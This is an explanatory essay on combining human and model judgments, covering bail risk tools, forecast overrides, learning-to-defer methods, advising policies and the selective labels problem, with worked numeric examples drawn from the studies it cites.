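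The judges' decisions differed from the recommendations in 30.1% of cases without the assessment and 24.5% with it. So the judges responded to the assessment, but they made just as many errors with it as without it. An error here means imposing cash bail on someone who would have caused no trouble if released on a signature, or releasing on a signature someone who then caused trouble.

The researchers could compare errors even though nobody knows what people given cash bail would have done if released on a signature. Judges received assessments in a random set of cases, so the groups with and without assessments should contain about the same share of people who would have caused no trouble. The researchers could count how many of those people the judges released on a signature. If the judges released more of them in one group, they must have imposed unnecessary bail on fewer people in that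 group.

The assessment never decided a case alone in the trial, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could calculate only a range for its performance. The range was narrow enough to show that following every recommendation would have led to more errors than the judges made, at least for missed court dates and new violent crime. The recommendations were too harsh and would have imposed cash bail on many people who didn't need it. A large language model also did worse than the judges.

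Judges did better than the tool in Dane County, but most judges in the other city did worse than theirs. The places and the tools differed, and the judges' skill may have differed too. Those in Dane County may have been more like the 10% in the other city who did better than their tool. The comparison also depends on how the harms are weighed. Someone who thinks a new violent crime is much worse than unnecessary bail might prefer the harsher tool. Ben-Michael and colleagues used interim data and present their results as an illustration of their method.

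The tools are often weak. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on risk scores in criminal courts. A standard measure of such scores, the AUC, is 0.5 when a score ranks people no better than chance and 1 when it ranks them perfectly. Pretrial tools scored between 0.64 and 0.73, compared with 0.85 for the chest X-ray system. A judge needs less skill to improve on a weak tool than on a strong one. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the tools have had modest effects at most on pretrial and sentencing decisions, partly because judges override them so often.

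Getting judges to follow a tool more often may not help much either. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before an election, judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed, and the judges soon went back to following the recommendations about as often as before. If most overrides are no better than random, reducing them should do some good. Perhaps there were too few extra detentions to make a visible difference, or many of the people detained would have stayed out of trouble anyway.

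### Sales forecasts

Companies were overriding software predictions long before the current interest in AI. In many companies, software forecasts each product's sales from past sales, and a planner then adjusts the forecast. The planner may know about a coming promotion or a lost customer that the software doesn't. Unlike a judge, the planner soon learns how much the company sold.

Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts and sales results from four companies. In three of the four, the planners' adjustments made forecasts more accurate on average. Large adjustments tended to help most, while small ones often reduced accuracy. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and more often went in the wrong direction, which suggests that the planners were too optimistic.

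A planner probably needs a good reason to change a forecast by half, but may change it by 3% just to feel involved. This complicates the case for limiting people to small changes. In the test-score experiments, such limits kept people from abandoning the model and did little harm to accuracy. At these companies, a limit would have blocked many of the most useful adjustments and allowed many of the harmful ones.

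### What a good override needs

An override improves accuracy only if the decision-maker knows something the model has missed that is important enough to change the answer. Suppose a model gives each of 100 loan applicants a 70% chance of repaying and recommends granting all 100 loans, and 70 of the applicants would repay. A loan officer learns that 20 of the 100 applicants have just lost their jobs.

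If only 6 of those 20 would repay, refusing them all gives 14 right answers instead of 6. But if 11 would repay, refusing them all gives 9 right answers instead of 11. The officer's information is true and relevant in both cases, since losing a job lowers the chance of repayment. In the second case, though, it lowers the chance only to 55%, so the officer should still grant the loans if both kinds of error are equally bad.

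The officer must also avoid acting on irrelevant information. Suppose that in the first case the officer also refuses 20 of the other applicants because they seemed nervous, which has nothing to do with repayment. Of those other applicants, 80% would repay, so 16 of the 20 refusals are wrong and four are right, a net loss of 12 correct decisions. The officer's good overrides added eight, so all the overrides together leave the bank with four fewer correct decisions. This officer would do better to accept every prediction, despite having useful private information.

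Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give remorse and a gang tattoo as examples of things a judge might notice and a risk score would miss. They also list demeanour and fatigue among the influences that may be of little or no use in judging risk. Judges may find it hard to tell the useful information from the rest.

Court records from Harris County, Texas, show that private information is common. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates. For each magistrate, they built every simple decision rule that fitted the decisions about as well as the best one. Depending on the magistrate, between 2% and 33% of decisions didn't fit any of these rules. The researchers read the records for a sample of those decisions. Every decision in the sample involved errors in the data, charges outside the county, or details of the case that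 weren't in the database.

So when these magistrates departed from their usual patterns, they generally had a reason that the data didn't show. The study did not check whether defendants went on to miss court or reoffend, so we can't tell from it whether the reasons were good. Some of the missing facts, such as charges from elsewhere, would also be easy for a county to add to its database, and a model could then use them just as well as a magistrate can.

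General knowledge gives a person a less lasting advantage over a model than facts about a case do. In an earlier experiment, people talking to a language model answered questions better than either did alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias* and found that people probably did well partly because they had some knowledge the model lacked. On factual questions, they may have given their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. That works less well as models' general knowledge grows, but a better model will still lack what a caller has just told a hotline worker.

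### Why confidence can't settle a disagreement

In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved that no simple rule for combining a person's probability with a model's is safe in general, even when both are perfectly calibrated. Such rules include averaging the two probabilities and following whichever of the two is more confident.

The theorem is about fixed rules that turn two or more calibrated probabilities into a yes or a no. Peng and colleagues call a rule *reliable* if, on every possible set of cases, it is at least as accurate as the least accurate of its sources. This is a very low bar. They proved that any reliable rule must always follow the same source, except when another source is completely certain. (Exact ties at 50% don't matter.)

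A contrived example shows how an ordinary rule can fail. A loan officer and a model each estimate the chance of default for 200 borrowers:

| Officer's estimate | Model's estimate | Borrowers | Defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 30 | 30 |
| 20% | 60% | 30 | 30 |
| 60% | 60% | 20 | 0 |
| 20% | 20% | 120 | 0 |

The officer and the model are both calibrated. The officer estimates a 60% chance of default for 50 borrowers, of whom 30 default, and a 20% chance for the other 150, of whom 30 default. The same is true of the model. If each predicts default whenever the estimate is above 50%, each is correct for 150 of the 200 borrowers, or 75%.

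The officer's and the model's estimates can be combined by averaging them or by following the more confident one. When one estimate is 60% and the other is 20%, the average is 40%, so averaging predicts repayment. Following the more confident estimate also predicts repayment, because 20% is further from 50% than 60% is. Both rules are wrong about all 60 borrowers on whom the officer and the model disagree, and about the 20 for whom both estimates are 60%. They are right about only 120 borrowers, or 60%, which is worse than either the officer or the model alone.

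Calibration doesn't prevent this, because it describes each source separately. The officer's 20% is correct on average for 150 borrowers but badly wrong for the 30 to whom the model gives 60%. Borrowers default whenever the two disagree and never otherwise. Someone who had seen how these loans turned out would notice this pattern and could use it to get all 200 right, but nobody could find it from the probabilities alone.

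The theorem rules out a method of combining predictions that works everywhere without further information. It doesn't rule out gains in a particular bank or hospital, and averaging will often work well. Peng and colleagues give two conditions that can make combining safe. One is that the sources make their predictions independently, as in the argument that a large jury is more accurate than any one juror. People and models can rarely meet this condition because they look at much the same evidence, as the radiologists did.

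The other condition is knowing how the person's predictions, the model's predictions and the outcomes are related, which an organisation can learn only by recording all three for the same cases. Using the earlier formula for the best weight on advice requires the same records, because the weight depends on how large the person's and the model's errors are and how closely those errors are related.

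The exception for certainty suggests a cautious arrangement in which one side makes the decisions and the other steps in only to correct obvious mistakes. A doctor might follow the model unless the X-ray belongs to a different patient. But the exception covers only real certainty. Calibrated 95% confidence isn't enough, because the 5% of errors may fall in the cases where the two disagree.

### Do laboratory experiments sell people short?

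Many experiments that find people add little may underestimate them, because the participants see only the same facts as the AI, or fewer. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi make a related point about experiments on judges, which simplify the information available in a real courtroom.

Information that only the person has makes the person and model together more accurate, but it doesn't help the model alone. If an experiment leaves out this information, the combination will look worse against the model than it would in practice, and the average synergy of −0.35 may be too low for jobs in which people have a lot of information that the AI lacks.

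The researchers in the radiology experiment controlled who saw the clinical history, so they could measure how much difference it made. Seeing the history made radiologists more accurate, as the objection predicts, but only by 4%. It had no detectable effect on how much they gained from the AI's predictions, which was nothing on average. The radiologists had useful private information but combined it badly with those predictions.

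Evidence from real workplaces is mixed. The sales planners had private information and improved the forecasts in three of four companies. At the Allegheny hotline, workers who could hear the caller and look up records avoided many of the mistakes that faulty scores might have caused. But the bail judges Angelova and colleagues studied also worked in real courtrooms, and nine out of ten did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

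Real settings also contain distractions and personal habits that an experiment may remove. In Harris County, Manchanda and colleagues matched similar cases and found that the same magistrate made the same decision 76% of the time, while different magistrates agreed about 55% of the time. Facts missing from the records may explain some of that disagreement, but they are unlikely to explain why one pair of magistrates disagreed so consistently, in 94% of cases involving defendants aged 24 or younger.

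## Can a model be trained for the decisions it leads to?

Radiologists misread good predictions and judges overrule them, so developers might do better to design a model for the way people will use it. They can train it to reduce pipeline loss (errors in the final decisions) instead of model loss (errors in the predictions). This has improved decisions in several experiments, but the gains have often been small, and many of the experiments used simulated people. The training also requires records of what people decided and how the cases turned out.

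### The more accurate model can be the worse one to consult

A busy decision-maker gains little from predictions that always need checking. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, turned this into a formula for someone who either accepts the model's prediction or ignores it and works out the case alone. A correct final decision earns 1 point and a wrong one loses β points. Working out the case costs λ points in time and effort and gives the right answer with probability a. If the model's confidence, p, is calibrated, the average payoffs are:

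accepting: p − (1 − p)β

working it out: a − (1 − a)β − λ

The person should accept if the first payoff is at least as large as the second. Rearranging gives c, the lowest confidence worth accepting:

c = a − λ / (1 + β)

Suppose a is 1, λ is 0.5 and β is 1, so the person always finds the right answer but spends half a point doing it. Then c is 1 − 0.5/2, or 0.75. (If an error lost 5 points instead of 1, c would be about 0.92.) Now compare two calibrated models:

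| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 74% on every case | 95% on half the cases, 50% on the rest |
| Accuracy | 74% | 72.5% |
| Predictions accepted | None | Half |
| Average payoff | 0.5 | 0.7 |

With model A, the person works out every case and earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, the same as with no model. With model B, the person accepts half the predictions, earning an average of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 on each, and earns 0.5 on each of the other cases. Model B makes more errors, but most of them are in cases where the person doesn't rely on it.

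A developer who chose by accuracy would pick model A. But developers usually train models with *log loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true answer. Log loss would favour model B here. Bansal and colleagues show that training with log loss can still produce the wrong model when the model is too simple to fit every case. Training may then improve the model slightly on hard cases, which the person would work out anyway, and make it worse on cases where the person would have accepted its prediction.

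### Training for the payoff

Bansal and colleagues trained two kinds of model with log loss on each of six datasets, then retrained them for the expected payoff to the person in the example above. Four of the datasets were real: two on credit, one on reoffending and one on deaths in hospital. Expected payoff rose in 10 of the 12 comparisons, but the payoff calculated from actual outcomes fell in nine of them, including all eight that used real data.

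The paper attributes this mainly to a mismatch between the quantity used in training and the one used to judge the results. The formula suggests a more specific reason. For each accepted case, the training score depends on the probability the model gave the true answer, not on whether its prediction was right. Suppose a model is 80% confident in each of 100 predictions and 80 of them are right. Accepting them all would earn (80 − 20)/100, or 0.6 per case. The training score counts 0.6 for each right prediction and −0.6 for each wrong one, which averages only 0.36. Since the person would earn 0.5 per case by working without the model, training pushes the model's confidence too low for the person to consult it, even though accepting its predictions would have earned more.

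The results for reoffending and one of the credit datasets fit this explanation. On both, the retrained models gave a payoff of exactly 0.5 by either measure, the same as the person gets alone. On that credit dataset, the payoff had been about 0.57 before retraining, and Bansal and colleagues note that the retrained model had learned to always be uncertain.

The researchers also searched through models with only two features each for the one with the best actual payoff. They found improvements on four of the six datasets, but the largest on real data was 0.007, so there was very little to gain, at least for models this simple.

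The experiments also had a technical problem. Training improves a model in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the loss. But if the person is going to ignore a prediction, changing it slightly doesn't affect the payoff, so the training has no direction to follow. Bansal and colleagues had to start from a model that was already accurate. Other researchers use a *surrogate loss*, a smoother quantity that is easier to reduce. A surrogate is *consistent* if, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, minimizing it also minimizes the loss that matters.

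### Learning to defer

Training is simpler for deferral, because the person then decides without seeing a prediction. Madras and colleagues called their method for this *learning to defer*. If s is 1 when the model defers and 0 when it predicts, the loss is:

loss = Σ [(1 − s) × model's loss + s × person's loss]

An older method, *rejection learning*, replaces the person's loss with a fixed charge for every deferral. The model then defers whenever its expected loss is higher than the charge, regardless of whether the person would do any better. Suppose a hospital has equal numbers of two types of X-ray:

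| | Model's error rate | Doctor's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 20% | 30% |
| Type 2 | 10% | 2% |

If deferring carries a fixed penalty equivalent to a 15% error rate, the model defers on type 1 and predicts on type 2. The overall error rate is then (30% + 10%)/2 = 20%, which is worse than the model alone (15%) or the doctor alone (16%). Learning to defer instead sends only type 2 to the doctor, which lowers the error rate to 11%.

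Madras and colleagues proved that the two methods are equivalent if the person's loss is the same on every case, because the fixed charge can then include that loss. Doctors find some cases harder than others, so the methods usually differ. To make training possible, they replaced s with a probability of deferring, which can change in small steps. They tested the method on simulated decision-makers, including one who was biased and one who was inconsistent.

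Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derived the best possible rule for deferring to a person when all errors are equally serious. Given an input x, the model should defer if the person is at least as likely to be right as the most probable answer.

They also found a consistent surrogate loss for learning this rule. The model gets one extra output, "defer", alongside the possible answers, and divides a total of 1 among them all. The loss for each training case is:

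−log(share given to the true answer) − log(share given to "defer")

The second term counts only if the person was right about that case. Suppose that in a group of similar scans, 70% show a tumour and the radiologist is right about 80%. The loss is smallest when "tumour", "no tumour" and "defer" have shares in the ratio 70 : 30 : 80, or about 0.39, 0.17 and 0.44. "Defer" has the largest share, so the radiologist gets the case. If the radiologist were right about only 60%, the shares would be about 0.44, 0.19 and 0.38, and the model would predict a tumour.

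The choice of loss can matter a great deal. When Mozannar and Sontag tried their own version of the loss from Madras and colleagues on a standard set of small photographs, the system learned never to defer to the person. The model had fitted its training images so closely that its loss on them was almost zero, while the person's loss had not changed, so deferring on those images looked worse than using the model's prediction.

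A more obvious method is to train one model for accuracy and another to predict when the person will be right, then use the answer from whichever of the first model or the person has the higher estimated probability of being right. This is also consistent, but it can need more data. With 2,000 training images and a simulated person who knew five of the ten categories, it got 62.3% right, compared with 70.1% for the surrogate loss.

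Mozannar and Sontag also used labels that online workers had given to 10,000 of the photographs. An average worker was right 95.2% of the time. The system trained with the surrogate loss was right 96.3% of the time and left the worker about 48% of the images. The two separate models reached 95.1%.

A model and a reviewer can be accurate together and still be unfair. In a test on offensive tweets, Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often harmless tweets in African-American English were flagged than other harmless tweets. The gap was 23 percentage points for the model alone and 3 for a simulated reviewer. When the two shared the work using the method with separate models, the gap rose to 45 points, which checking each of them separately would not have revealed.

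Researchers have since extended deferral to include choosing what information the person should see. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) shows that a natural surrogate objective for this can choose the wrong person. In its example, the first expert's expected loss is 0.10 without extra information and 0.90 with it, while the second expert's is 0.20 either way. The best choice is the first expert without the information. But one version of the surrogate scores each expert by twice the square root of the product of the two losses, which gives 0.60 for the first expert and 0.40 for the second. It therefore picks the second expert, because an option that nobody would use raises the first expert's score.

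### Training the model to specialise

If a person will handle some of the cases, the model doesn't need to be accurate on them. In *Learning to Complement Humans*, Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020) trained a model together with the rule for when to ask a person, so that each could adapt to the other.

For every past case, their system starts with the model's probabilities, the person's recorded answer, and a number q between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight the person's answer gets. It blends the two:

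blend = q × person's answer + (1 − q) × model's probabilities

The loss is the error of the blend plus q times a penalty for asking. Training adjusts the model and q together. Where q is close to 1, the model's errors barely affect the loss, so training mainly improves the model where q is lower.

In use, the system asks the person if q is greater than (1 − q) times the model's highest probability. With q at 0.45, it would not ask if the model were 90% sure, because 0.55 × 0.9 is about 0.50, which is more than q. It would ask if the model were 60% sure, because 0.55 × 0.6 is 0.33, which is less than q.

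Wilder and colleagues compared joint training with training the model first and the rule afterwards. One task used volunteers' classifications of galaxies and the other pathologists' readings of lymph-node slides for signs that breast cancer had spread. They also tested a version that estimates how useful the person's answer would be before asking for it. For that version, joint training reduced the loss on the galaxies by an average of 39% with the simplest model but by about 9% with larger ones. On the slides, the average reduction was 4.5% with the simplest model and close to zero with the largest.

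A simple model can't be accurate on every case, so it matters which cases it gets right. A larger model can be accurate on more of them, so the gains from specialising may be smaller with today's models than in these experiments, where all the models were tiny by current standards. Joint training helped more when a missed cancer was counted as twice as bad as a false alarm, because training then had to prioritise which errors to avoid.

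The jointly trained model specialised in the slides that pathologists most often misread. More than 68% of the pathologists' errors were on just 10% of the slides. The separately trained model was wrong about 29% of these difficult slides, and the jointly trained model got them all right, but it made more errors on slides that pathologists almost always read correctly. The overall loss fell by 2%. The difficult group contained only about 13 of the 127 slides, so the pattern might differ at another hospital.

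### When the person knows something the deferral rule doesn't

A deferral rule has to predict whether the person or the model will do better before the person has looked at the case. In effect, it sorts cases into groups and estimates how often the person is right in each. Nalisnick and colleagues proved that even if every estimate is correct, the rule is the best possible only if no group mixes cases that should go to the person with cases that should go to the model.

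This creates a problem with very skilled people. The more their accuracy varies between kinds of case, the finer the groups have to be. A rule that could track all of that variation might contain so much information about the cases that it could make the predictions itself, and the organisation might no longer need the person.

Information that only the worker has creates a harder limit. Suppose 100 hotline calls look identical in the county's records, and the model would be right on 80 of them. In 40 of the calls, the caller gives a detailed account, and the worker would be right on 38 (95%). In the other 60, the caller is vague, and the worker would be right on 36 (60%). The worker would be right on only 74 calls in total, so the best rule based on the records never defers to the worker and gets 80 decisions right.

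If the model is right 80% of the time in both groups, sending only the detailed calls to the worker would give 38 + 48 = 86 right decisions. But the records don't show which calls are detailed, and more records of the same kind wouldn't help. Nalisnick and colleagues show that this loss disappears only if the private information never changes whether the worker or the model is more likely to be right.

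Nalisnick and colleagues found that private information is no such obstacle when the worker's judgment is combined with the model's prediction, because that judgment reflects some of what the worker heard. However, somebody then has to judge every case, so the organisation loses the labour savings that made deferral attractive.

Deferral also has practical limits. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) point out that the law may not allow a model to decide alone, and that a surge of patients could make doctors less accurate than they were when the hospital collected its records. They instead leave the model as it is and teach people when to rely on it.

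### Learning when to give advice

When a person must make every decision, developers can still choose which of the model's errors to reduce and when to show its predictions. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2022), in *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings*, weight each error by the chance that it will affect the decision:

training loss = average of (chance the person accepts the advice × model's loss)

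If a doctor would accept contrary advice 90% of the time for one kind of case and 10% for another, an error in the first kind counts nine times as much as one in the second. The method also adds a penalty whenever the advice contradicts the person's judgment, because resolving a disagreement takes time. If the person is more likely to reject the advice than accept it, the system gives no advice.

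Wolczynski and colleagues propose estimating the chance that a person will accept advice by recording the person's own decisions, how confident they were, and whether they then accepted contrary advice. This avoids Bansal and colleagues' assumption that people accept advice exactly when they should. But the estimate can go out of date. Training gives little weight to cases where the doctor usually ignores the model, so the model's predictions there may stay poor. A doctor who later began to trust the model in those cases could make worse decisions. The researchers tested their method only on simulated people.

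Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, tested a learned advising policy on real people. Participants estimated the risk that a defendant would break the terms of pretrial release. A risk model also made an estimate. The advising policy, a second model, compared the two estimates and showed participants the risk model's only if it was likely to be more accurate than theirs. Participants could then change their answer.

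The researchers trained the policy on 6,250 predictions from earlier participants who had worked without advice. They then tested it on new participants, 1,096 of whom made 54,800 predictions across five versions of the experiment. The score below is 1 minus the average squared error, so higher is better.

| When participants saw the model's estimate | Score |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 |
| At random | 0.755 |
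| Always, after making their own estimate | 0.770 |
| When the learned policy chose to show it | 0.781 |
| Only when it really was more accurate | 0.825 |

The risk model alone scored about 0.80, so people with the learned policy still did slightly worse than the model. They did slightly better on a second measure, which doesn't square the error. The result in the last row can't be achieved in practice, because it requires knowing the outcome in advance, but it shows how much a better policy could add. The learned policy made the right choice about 74% of the time.

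People also followed the advice more often when they saw less of it. When they saw a model estimate that differed from their own, they adopted it unchanged in 74% of cases if the learned policy chose when to show it, compared with 31% if they always saw it. Part of this difference may be because the policy picked cases where the advice was more useful. But even among participants who were shown advice at random, those who saw it less often followed it more.

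The learned policy also changed the kinds of errors people made. When the researchers counted any estimate above 30% as "high risk", participants under the policy wrongly rated 23% of the defendants who kept to their release terms as high risk, compared with 38% among participants who always saw the advice. But they missed 51% of the defendants who broke their terms, compared with 42%. A court that cared most about preventing violations might prefer to show the advice every time. The participants were online workers, and judges might respond differently.

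Advice that is more accurate than the person doesn't necessarily improve the decision, since the person may ignore it or misread it. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, therefore base the choice on the decisions themselves:

value of showing = error rate without the advice − error rate with it

If people make errors in 30% of one kind of case without advice and 20% with it, showing the advice lowers their error rate by 10 percentage points. If their error rate in another kind of case rises from 10% to 15% with advice, the system should hide it. The researchers proved that when there is a limit on how often the system can give advice, the best policy is to show it where it reduces errors most, and never where it increases them.

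A person can't decide the same case for the first time twice, so Giacchetta and colleagues gave each case to at least two people, one with the advice and one without. The comparison is fair only if the people are interchangeable and whether they saw the advice is unrelated to how well they were likely to do. Every kind of case must also appear both with and without advice. If a hospital has always shown its doctors every prediction, nobody can tell from its records what the doctors would have done without the predictions.

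In two experiments, the learned policy matched or beat letting people choose when to see the advice, depending on the task. It might have done better still, but people seemed less willing to follow advice they hadn't asked for. *When not to help* (2025) models whether the person follows the advice at each step, though it assumes the advice is always right.

### The records each method needs

All these methods require more than the usual pairs of features and correct answers.

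| Method | Records needed | What must stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Training for the payoff | Outcomes, the person's accuracy, and the costs of errors and effort | When people accept a prediction |
| Learning to defer and joint training | Outcomes and people's own decisions on the same cases | How accurate people are on each kind of case |
| Weighting errors by acceptance | As for deferral, plus people's confidence and responses to contrary advice | How readily people accept advice |
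| Learning when to show advice | Outcomes and people's decisions on similar cases, ideally both with and without advice | How advice changes people's decisions |

Organisations can fill some gaps in their data on human decisions. For the photographs labelled by online workers, Mozannar and Sontag had workers' answers for only 5,000 training images, so they trained a model to predict when a worker would be wrong and used its predictions for another 50,000. Madras and colleagues suggest pooling decisions from many people, arguing that people tend to make similar errors. That might work for volunteers looking at photographs, but looks less promising for the Harris County magistrates, who often disagreed with each other.

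Software experts are easier to study than human ones. Montreuil and colleagues assume that once they have a piece of information, they can give it to every expert and see how each one's prediction changes. A program can be run again on the same question with the new information added, but a radiologist will remember having seen the scan.

Every method in the table needs known outcomes, or a trusted substitute such as the consensus of more than 30 volunteers on each galaxy. Noti and Chen could use only defendants who had been released, so their advising policy might work less well for the people judges usually detain.

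### Simulated people and real ones

Researchers can use a simulated person to test whether a method works as intended. They can make the person expert at five categories and very poor at the other five, then check whether the system defers on the right ones. Simulating thousands of decisions also costs almost nothing. But, as with Raji and Liu's simulated judges, the results depend on the researchers' assumptions about how people behave.

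Recorded decisions from real people include the errors they make, such as the pathologists' difficulty with one small group of slides. These records work best for training a model to defer cases to a person, because the person who made the record and the person who receives the deferred case both decide without seeing a prediction. Even then, deferral may change the job, since a pathologist who used to see a mixture of slides may now see only the difficult ones, and may slow down or tire more quickly.

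Old records are a weaker guide when the model assists a person who makes the decision. They show how people responded to the old model's predictions, and retraining changes those predictions. If the new model is confident more often, for example, people may start to give high confidence less weight. The developer would then have to collect new decisions and train again.

Hilgard, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Representations by Humans, for Humans*, did this in an experiment. Their system learned to display a three-dimensional cloud of points as a flat picture, so that people could tell whether the points formed an X or an O. It didn't recommend an answer. The researchers showed people the current pictures, recorded their answers, and trained a small model to imitate those answers. They used this model to improve the display, then repeated the process with the new pictures.

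Twelve computer science students took part, and their average accuracy rose from 68% in the first round to 91% in the fifth. They never saw a prediction or learned whether they had been right, so the improvement probably came mostly from the pictures, though practice may have helped. People couldn't make sense of some of the early pictures, even though those pictures contained everything a program needed to classify every shape correctly.

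The imitation only had to be accurate for pictures similar to the current ones, because the researchers updated it with new answers after each round. The method therefore tolerates more error than training once on a fixed simulation, but people have to keep answering while the model changes. That was easy with 12 students and a task that took seconds. In a bank, each round could mean waiting years to find out which loans were repaid.

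None of these studies trained a model on decisions that professionals made while using it in their everyday work. Wilder and colleagues' experiments with pathologists' readings came closest, but the pathologists had read the slides without the model, and the researchers only simulated asking them. Training on a working pipeline would mean recording the model's prediction, the professional's decision and the actual outcome, then doing so again after every substantial change to the model.

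## Why are the outcomes of many decisions never observed?

An organisation can easily record what its model predicted and what its staff decided, but outcomes are harder to record because the decision often determines whether anyone can observe them. A bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, and a court never learns how a defendant it kept in jail would have behaved if released. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). A label is the recorded outcome of a case, and *selective labels* are outcomes that exist only for cases decided one way.

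### The loans the bank didn't make

Suppose 1,000 loan applicants look identical to a bank's model, but half show a warning sign that only the loan officer can see, such as evasive answers about other debts. The officer lends only to the other half.

| | Applicants | Would default | What the bank records |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning sign | 500 | 50 (10%) | 500 loans, 50 defaults |
| Warning sign | 500 | 200 (40%) | No loans, no outcomes |
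| Total | 1,000 | 250 (25%) | 500 loans, 50 defaults |

The records show a default rate of 10%, but the true rate among all the applicants is 25%.

Suppose the bank retrains its model on these records and removes the officer. The warning sign isn't one of the model's inputs, so the model gives every applicant of this kind a 10% chance of default. If the bank earns 1 unit on each repaid loan and loses 5 on each default, lending is profitable as long as fewer than one in six borrowers (16.7%) default. At 10%, the bank would lend to all 1,000 applicants and expect a profit of 900 − 500 = 400 units. But 250 of them would default and only 750 would repay, so the bank would lose 500 units (750 − 1,250 = −500), whereas it made 200 with the officer.

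Developers normally test a model by holding back some records and comparing its predictions with them. This test would not have revealed the bank's problem, because it would have shown that 10% was exactly right. More records wouldn't have helped either, since a million loans chosen by the same officer would still show 10%.

The missing outcomes also hide the officer's errors. Of the 500 applicants the officer refused, 300 would have repaid. A full pipeline loss would include those 300 lost customers as well as the 50 defaults, but the bank can count only the defaults. It can't even tell whether the refusals were worthwhile. (They were, because lending to those 500 people would have earned 300 units and lost 1,000.)

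D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes meeting this problem while advising a small-loans company. When an officer had approved someone the model would have refused, the company could check the repayment record to see which of them was right. It had no such record for applicants whom an officer had refused but the model would have approved. The company could therefore find out how a stricter model would perform, but not whether a model could safely offer credit to more people.

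Missing outcomes can also make fairness checks fail. One common measure compares the share of good borrowers in each of two groups who get a loan. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, point out that if a bank calculates this from approved applicants alone, the gap is always zero, because everyone in the calculation got a loan. The share is 100% in both groups, however many good borrowers the bank turned away in one of them. The same problem may mislead regulators. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, and Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, warn that accuracy calculated from observed outcomes may be higher than the true accuracy.

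### Using the cases that look alike

A common correction uses approved applicants to represent similar applicants who were refused. If a bank approved one in four self-employed applicants, each of those loans would count four times. This works if the decision was unrelated to the outcome among people with similar records, an assumption known as *missing at random*. Every kind of applicant must also have had some chance of approval. If that chance was very small, a few loans would represent many people, and the estimate could be far off.

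In the example, reweighting leaves the estimate at 10% because all 1,000 applicants look alike. The assumption fails whenever the decision-maker makes good use of private information.

Comparisons between people who received different decisions are more believable when researchers can record everything the decision-maker saw. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) uses a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment in four Utah counties, where judges made the first bail decision from an online file, without a hearing. The researchers obtained the same material, including the arresting officer's sworn account, and used a language model to convert the text into numbers they could adjust for. They could then compare people with similar files who had received different decisions.

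This lets the researchers estimate how well judges alone, judges with the assessment, and the assessment alone would do. In Dane County, where judges may have known things that the data left out, Ben-Michael and colleagues could give only a range for the assessment alone. The Utah estimates still depend on the researchers having captured everything relevant in the files. They also rest on few lenient decisions, since judges working without the assessment ordered release without cash bail in only about 18% of cases.

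### Lenient and strict decision-makers

Differences between decision-makers can reveal some of the missing outcomes. If a second officer received 1,000 applicants drawn at random from the same pool and lent to all of them, the bank would see the 25% default rate directly. Few officers are that lenient, but smaller differences in leniency are useful too.

Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a method called *contraction*. Suppose a bank randomly assigns 1,000 loan applicants to each of two officers. The lenient officer approves 800, of whom 120 default, and the strict one approves 600, of whom 65 default. The bank takes the lenient officer's 800 loans, whose outcomes it knows, and has the model reject the 200 it rates riskiest. If 70 of those defaulted, the remaining 600 loans include 50 defaults. The model has then approved as many loans as the strict officer, with 15 fewer defaults.

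The comparison assumes that the two officers' applicants were alike. It also favors the model, because the lenient officer had already refused 200 people, perhaps based on information the model didn't have, and a model working alone might have approved some of them. The method can't test a model that would approve more than 800 applicants, because nobody has made the additional loans.

According to *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023), Lakkaraju and colleagues and Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) used such comparisons to show that algorithms could do better than some judges at reducing reoffending. The 2023 paper goes further by using differences between decision-makers to train a model. It treats the assignment of cases as an *instrument*, which is something that affects whether an outcome is observed but is otherwise unrelated to that outcome. Randomly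 assigning loan applicants to lenient or strict officers qualifies, as long as the officer doesn't affect repayment in another way, such as by offering better terms.

Agreement between decision-makers can also be informative. The same paper describes a proposal by De-Arteaga and colleagues to fill in a bad outcome wherever several experts would consistently refuse a case. This is reasonable if experts agree only about near-certain failures, but it would produce large errors in the loan example. If every officer refused applicants with the warning sign, the bank would record 500 defaults instead of the 200 that would have occurred, and put the overall default rate at 55%.

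### Settling for a range

The bank can calculate a range for the default rate without assuming anything about the people it refused. The rate among all 1,000 applicants is 5% if all 500 people refused would have repaid, and 55% if all of them would have defaulted. Statisticians call these limits *bounds*. The true rate must lie between them, but the bank can't tell from them whether it is below the 16.7% at which lending to everyone breaks even. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) notes that bounds are always available but may be too wide to support a policy recommendation.

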